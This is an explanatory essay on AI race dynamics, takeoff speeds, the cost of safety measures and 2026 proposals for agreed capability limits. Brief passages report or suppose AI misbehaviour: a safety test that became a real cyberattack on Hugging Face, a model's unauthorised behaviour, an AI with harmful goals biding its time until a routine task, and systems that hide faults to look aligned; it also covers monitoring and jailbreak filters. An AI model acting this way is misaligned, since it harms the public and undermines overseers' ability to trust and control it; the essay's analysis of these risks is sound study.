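Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks "fast" and "slow" takeoff are unclear concepts. Under one common definition, from Christiano, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Larsen considers this arbitrary. He also thinks the terms make it easy to bring in unstated assumptions, such as that a slow takeoff gives people time to recognize the danger or makes alignment much easier. He would rather ask when AI will reach particular milestones, such as automating coding, all AI research or nearly the whole economy, and how far apart those milestones will be.

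Someone who replied to Larsen agreed that the names are bad but defended the underlying distinction between smooth and sudden progress, on the grounds that it had been a main source of disagreement in AI safety for about ten years. Both points seem fair. Kokotajlo's FOOM combines rapid progress with a single winning laboratory, and his gradual scenario combines slow progress with widely shared power. But progress could also be very fast at five companies at once, or slow and still leave one country in charge.

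Milestones also make it easier to judge how much a delay matters. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August, a vastly superhuman one in November and a superintelligence in December. The gaps are five months, three months and one month. A two-month safety delay would take up less than half of the first gap but would be twice as long as the last. So a project may do better to incur its alignment taxes early, provided that it can study the relevant problems before the dangerous systems exist.

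### Slowing the race by agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a way to avoid choosing between safety and the lead. In its scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Larsen, who led the project, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

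In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments control the supply of new AI chips, track down an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, keep those AIs under tight guard and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment.

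Under the ceiling, a laboratory that stops to fix a safety problem doesn't hand control of the future to a rival. The deal removes most of the date competition from AI development instead of seeking a safe design that could win the existing contest. Kokotajlo compared the expense of safety to the money carmakers spend on seat belts and airbags, but 80,000 Hours also reports his warning that AI safety may take extra time, for instance through longer training. Plan A is mainly a way to give developers that time.

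Some date pressure remains, but the deadline is years away instead of months. China or the United States could hide the missing 1.5% of chips and secretly train a dangerous AI, which the planners estimate would take more than a decade. The treaty could also collapse, and the race would then resume even faster, with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before, so the plan calls for destroying data centres built after the deal.

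A slow takeoff that looks safe from a FOOM can still turn into a contest over cost and performance that the more productive side wins. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years (1.25^10 ≈ 9.3). Astral Codex Ten points out that this could start another arms race. The plan therefore limits economic growth as well.

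The plan's writers see only a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt it or something similar, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. In August 2026 he told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he might have been wrong to have so little happen in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious regulation at home would make a deal more likely.

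### What kind of race is it in 2026?

AI companies behave as though date matters enormously. According to Rodriguez, the laboratories forgo stronger security because it would slow them down. Kokotajlo reported in 2025 that security staff at leading laboratories assume the Chinese government has probably already got in. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of OpenBrain's Agent-2. A laboratory that saves a few weeks by neglecting security could lose far more of its lead than that in one theft.

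The companies also put much of their effort into AI research. Kokotajlo complained to 80,000 Hours that they are automating their own jobs first, when it would be much better for the world if they automated those last. One policy on his list would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research and development. A company that only wanted a better product next year would also spend heavily on research, so the spending doesn't prove that a company is in a date competition. But Kokotajlo's median forecast in July 2026 was that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and anyone who expects that has a strong reason to hurry.

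The market for today's models is more like the gradual scenario. Customers compare quality and price, and can switch if a safety measure makes a product worse. Their payments help buy the computing power for the next model, so a company that falls behind on cost or performance now may also reach important milestones later. Safety measures that reduce sales can therefore hurt a company both in the current market and in the race to those milestones. Similarly, AI systems in Final Conflict have to please ordinary buyers while the factions fight over something larger.

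Nobody has yet shown that arriving first wins the larger contest. At the start of 2026, AI Futures Project saw several American companies competing for the lead, which is not what a FOOM would look like once under way. So far, the companies seem to be competing on performance and cost but expecting the race to become a competition on date. They could be right, since the speed-ups in *AI 2027* are also modest at first.

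The companies' intentions may be changing a little. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that until recently they had basically planned to race ahead without slowing for safety. He was encouraged that 1,000 employees signed a petition saying the government should be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries, and that OpenAI and Anthropic called the petition reasonable.

A slowdown in one country might also shrink its lead by less than the length of the slowdown. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If the leader pauses for six months and the follower loses four months as a result, the lead shrinks by only two. In *AI 2027*, China has mostly stopped benefiting from American progress by the time OpenBrain slows down, because it has lost its last spy in the company and has to train its own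 models. The same pause would therefore shrink the lead less while the follower still depends on the leader.

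## Whether competition favours AI built without safeguards

Kokotajlo came up with the three kinds of competitiveness while puzzling over a pessimistic argument about economies run by AI. The economist Robin Hanson describes one such economy in *The Age of Em* (2016), where the workers are uploaded human minds he calls "ems". Copying an em costs little more than the hardware it runs on, so employers copy the most productive ones until wages fall close to the cost of running them. Ems that take long holidays can't pay for their hardware. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggests that competition might go further and remove consciousness and enjoyment if they stop being useful for work. The result, which he compares to a Disneyland without children, would be enormous technological achievement with nobody to benefit from it.

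Writing for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo summarised the fear that hyper-efficient self-replicators would come to fill every role in the economy and spend no time on art, philosophy or leisure. Some value might survive, but the situation would be Malthusian, with nearly everyone living at subsistence. He then asked whether the same argument applies to ethics. On this reasoning, at least one unaligned AI will be willing to cut ethical corners that aligned AIs won't, which will give it an advantage, so perhaps we should be pessimistic about every plan in which aligned AI has to compete with unaligned AI.

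The argument that competition favours AI built without safeguards needs four premises. The first is that some AIs cut corners that aligned ones won't. The second is that cutting those corners makes them cheaper or more capable. The third is that competition is intense enough for that gain to decide who wins. The fourth is that selection has time to take effect before something else determines the outcome.

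### Who cuts corners, and how much it helps

If thousands of owners build AIs, somebody will surely skimp on safety, but if only a few companies build them, the risk of that depends on how close the race is. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of research with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models developers that split their spending between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Safety tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when developers are evenly matched. A small lead can be especially bad, because those behind may try to catch up by trading safety for performance. This is only a model, but today's leading companies look much closer to evenly matched than to a monopoly.

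However, an aligned AI can copy some of its rivals' corner-cutting. An AI that wants people to have art and leisure doesn't need either for itself. It can work as hard as its rivals and give people the proceeds later. It falls behind only where alignment itself is a disadvantage, for example because it requires extra checking or rules out profitable lies.

Kokotajlo's main reply was that sacrificing what people value may bring only small gains, in which case we need to worry only about extremely intense competition on cost and performance. But he also noted that such competition is probably most intense when there is no competition on date, because small differences then have time to outweigh luck.

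Suppose unaligned AI designs start with 1% of the economy, every design reinvests its earnings, and skipping safeguards lets the unaligned ones grow 10% more than the others in each round. After n rounds, the ratio of unaligned to aligned AI is 1.1^n / 99, so the unaligned designs catch up after about 48 rounds. With a 50% advantage they need about 11 rounds, and with a 1% advantage about 460. A smaller advantage therefore delays the bad outcome but doesn't prevent it. A 1% advantage would leave people several centuries to respond if a round takes a year, but less than forty years if it takes a month.

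In real markets, product quality and luck can easily matter more over a few years than a safety overhead of 10%. Liu (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pauses Frontier Model Training for Two Weeks*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion and Anthropic's was more than $11.5 billion. The cost of safeguards probably didn't cause a gap that large.

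### The moderate date competition

If the contest for control of the future ends early, selection has little time to remove what people value. But aligning AI may take time too, so a very early end is also grim. Kokotajlo concluded that perhaps we should hope for something in between, in which control of the future is "a moderate date competition".

A good outcome requires the contest to be decided after someone has built a competitive aligned AI (time A) but before selection has removed what people value (time S). If D is the time at which the contest is decided, and all three times are measured from when somebody can first build competitive unaligned AI, this means A < D < S. No such D exists unless A is less than S.

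If alignment takes 3 years and selection takes 20, a contest decided in year 10 comes after aligned AI exists and before selection has removed most of what is worth saving. If alignment takes 30 years instead, no date works, because little worth saving remains by the time there is an aligned AI to win. A FOOM might decide the contest within a few months, which is too early unless alignment is nearly finished when it starts. In Gradual Economic Takeover, the contest could take decades to decide or might never be decided, so a good outcome depends on keeping selection slow.

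The two times also affect each other. Unaligned systems that have had the market to themselves for A years will have customers and money when the first aligned system appears, which makes it harder for aligned systems to compete. A method that people rush to finish may also carry a higher alignment tax, which shortens S. Researchers who halve a small tax roughly double S, even if they don't make the first aligned system arrive any sooner.

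Kokotajlo didn't offer this hope as a plan. Nobody can choose D directly, and the timing only gives people a chance, since a misaligned design can win a moderate date competition as easily as an aligned one.

### What safety has cost so far

How long selection takes depends on the size of the tax, which people have been measuring for several years. When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT to follow instructions, the model got worse at some standard tests of question answering and translation. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, mixing some of the original training data back in mostly fixed this. On prompts written by OpenAI's users, human judges on average preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion and was also given examples in its prompt. Jan Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as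 much as developing GPT-3, and most of that expense wouldn't grow with the size of the model.

This is a negative tax compared with an untrained model. But a company that cuts corners would still train its model to be helpful, skipping only the parts that make a model refuse things, and might do even better. Leike noted that the comparison leaves out content restrictions. He gave the example of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose cautious safeguards made some legitimate uses harder. Its less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, were more widely adopted, though they differed in other ways too.

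More recent studies have found performance losses ranging from large to none. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took models trained to reason step by step and trained them further to refuse harmful requests. Training on curt refusals cut average accuracy on maths and science questions by about 31%. Training on examples that included reasoning about the request cut it by only about 7%, but left the models much more likely to give harmful answers than training on curt refusals did. This suggests that results depend heavily on the safety training method, and that an easy method can be a bad choice.

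Filtering the training data did better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text relevant to biological weapons. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. It was also hard to teach the filtered models the missing material afterwards, although they could still use it if it was in the prompt.

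Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something similar on a commercial scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), removing cyberattack material from training lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. A company that sells security testing might count the 9.5-point drop as a loss of performance, but Moonshot intended it, and the drop was evidently modest.

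Safeguards also vary in how much they cost to run. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the filters reduced the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. Anthropic's next version, announced in January 2026, increased computing power by only about 1%.

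A newer and broader safeguard is OpenAI's monitoring of its own models while it trains and tests them. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20%, which Liu says is relative to the computing power used to run the monitored models and varies a lot between tasks. If those runs used half of a company's computing power, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

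There is much less evidence about delay, and none of these results shows how many weeks a safeguard added to a release. The closest evidence is OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026, which followed several incidents, including a safety test that turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models it intended to release. Some of the work then resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause.

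We can't say that the tax was two weeks, because we don't know when the later models would otherwise have appeared. Some users also complained that outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a training run that is going badly. In September, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers presumably want, but OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

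On this evidence, leaving out safeguards gives developers a fairly small advantage in performance and cost, and that advantage may be shrinking. For today's models, this weakens the argument that competition favours AI built without safeguards. The evidence is less informative about later models, because most of these safeguards block misuse or catch bad behaviour rather than giving an AI the right goals, and nobody can measure how much a method that doesn't exist yet would reduce performance or raise costs.

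### Saving the expensive safeguards for the riskiest tasks

*Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* argues that developers could keep very expensive safeguards for the small share of tasks that could end in catastrophe. Estimates of the cost of safety usually assume that developers apply safeguards to every task. If 1% of tasks use ten times the computing power, the total rises by 0.01 × 9, or 9%. If 0.1% use a hundred times as much, it rises by 9.9%. The share has to stay small, because using a hundred times as much on 1% of tasks would almost double the total.

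Developers could use the extra computing power to supervise the AI heavily while it works, or to run a separate model chosen for its transparency and reliability. To find the dangerous tasks, they could start with obvious ones, such as building and releasing new AI. They could also design their systems so that the critical decisions happen in only a few places. Companies already do this with money by letting a few trusted employees use the bank account directly and making everyone else ask.

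One reader replied that companies already screen prompts for dangerous requests and put fewer controls on weaker models. These practices partly overlap with the proposal, but the filters mostly block requests, whereas the proposal is to carry out important work more carefully.

A more serious problem is that risk may be spread over too many tasks, which the article accepts is possible. An AI with harmful goals could wait for a task that looks routine before acting on them. The attack on Hugging Face began as a test, so a company that used its best safeguards only on released products would not have had them on. Concentrating safeguards on a few tasks seems most promising when the danger comes from what the task can affect, such as a weapons database, and least promising when it comes from the AI itself.

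### A tax that changes as AI improves

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, defines the safety tax as the ratio of safety investment to capability investment that a technology needs at each level of capability, so the tax can change as capability grows (*Safety tax functions*, 2024). Some safety problems only have to be solved once. Error-correcting codes, for example, deal with noisy signals and need very little further investment. Other problems are ongoing, as in computer security, where new systems keep creating new weaknesses. Most technologies probably fall in between, with a tax that peaks while people are still working out how to make them safe and is lower afterwards.

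He guesses that whether people can coordinate depends most on how high the tax peaks, then on how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and the level at which the tax settles. A peak of 0.1% would be fairly easy to manage, while having to spend a thousand times as much on safety as on capabilities would take very serious coordination.

This helps separate two worries that are easy to confuse. In Hanson's and Bostrom's economies, selection has unlimited time to act, so the outcome depends mainly on the final level of the tax. A FOOM may be over long before the tax reaches that level, so its outcome depends on whether the leading project can bear the tax at its peak. A world could fail at that stage even if the tax would have become negligible in the long run.

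Cotton-Barratt's *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024) places the peak of the safety tax at mild to moderate superintelligence. Systems about as clever as people would struggle to build an independent power base, and by the time AI is vastly cleverer, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of supervising it. In between, AI may automate research into capabilities faster than research into safety, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to score. That would raise the tax when mistakes are most dangerous.

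Cotton-Barratt was "not super confident" about any of this. A commenter gave only a 30–40% chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if it tried to do what people want. Cotton-Barratt replied that his argument needs only the weaker skill of reasoning well about factual questions whose answers nobody can yet test. If he is right about the peak, the small taxes measured in 2025 and 2026 come from the low part of the curve, and we shouldn't expect them to stay that small.

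### Reducing the tax or getting everyone to pay it

Christiano's two responses to the alignment tax challenge different premises. One is for researchers to reduce the tax, either by finding ways to align the algorithms people already use or by advancing others that are easier to align. This shrinks the gain from skipping safeguards, as when Anthropic cut the overhead of its filters from 23.7% to about 1%. The other is to persuade developers individually to accept the tax, or to arrange for all of them to accept it together so that the careful ones don't fall behind.

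Money can help with the second, but it is easy to spend badly. In the model from *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, subsidising a safety-conscious developer can make things worse, because its rivals may take more risks to keep up. A modest subsidy usually does more good if it goes to the leader. The paper tentatively recommends attaching conditions to subsidies, such as offering cheaper computing power to developers who pass a safety audit.

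Kokotajlo's alignment competition would change the contest, because being more aligned would help a system win. In the discussion of his post on AI Impacts, he answered the objection that competitiveness is about whether aligned AI can compete with unaligned AI by saying that he sometimes wanted to compare AI designs in general, including ones that aren't safety proposals.

The objection to the word is correct, but the hope is reasonable. A bank that pays extra for an AI it can trust with its accounts already creates a small alignment competition. But buyers reward whatever looks aligned to them, so a system that hides its faults well could win.

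### The 2026 proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit. They argued that shared rules would stop careful companies from being left behind (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

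Like Plan A, this would limit competition on what Kokotajlo calls performance. Companies could still compete on cost within that limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes commercial competition as a good thing that drives progress and prevents a concentration of power.

The proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it and what would happen if one didn't. Under Plan A, by contrast, governments would handle enforcement. Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That criticism seems too harsh for a first offer, but a company that expects its rivals to cheat has little reason to accept the proposal as it stands.

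It does suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among five equally likely options, so lower is better. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the idea a week earlier.

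Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work together, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company could then stay under the limit while its systems kept getting more capable.
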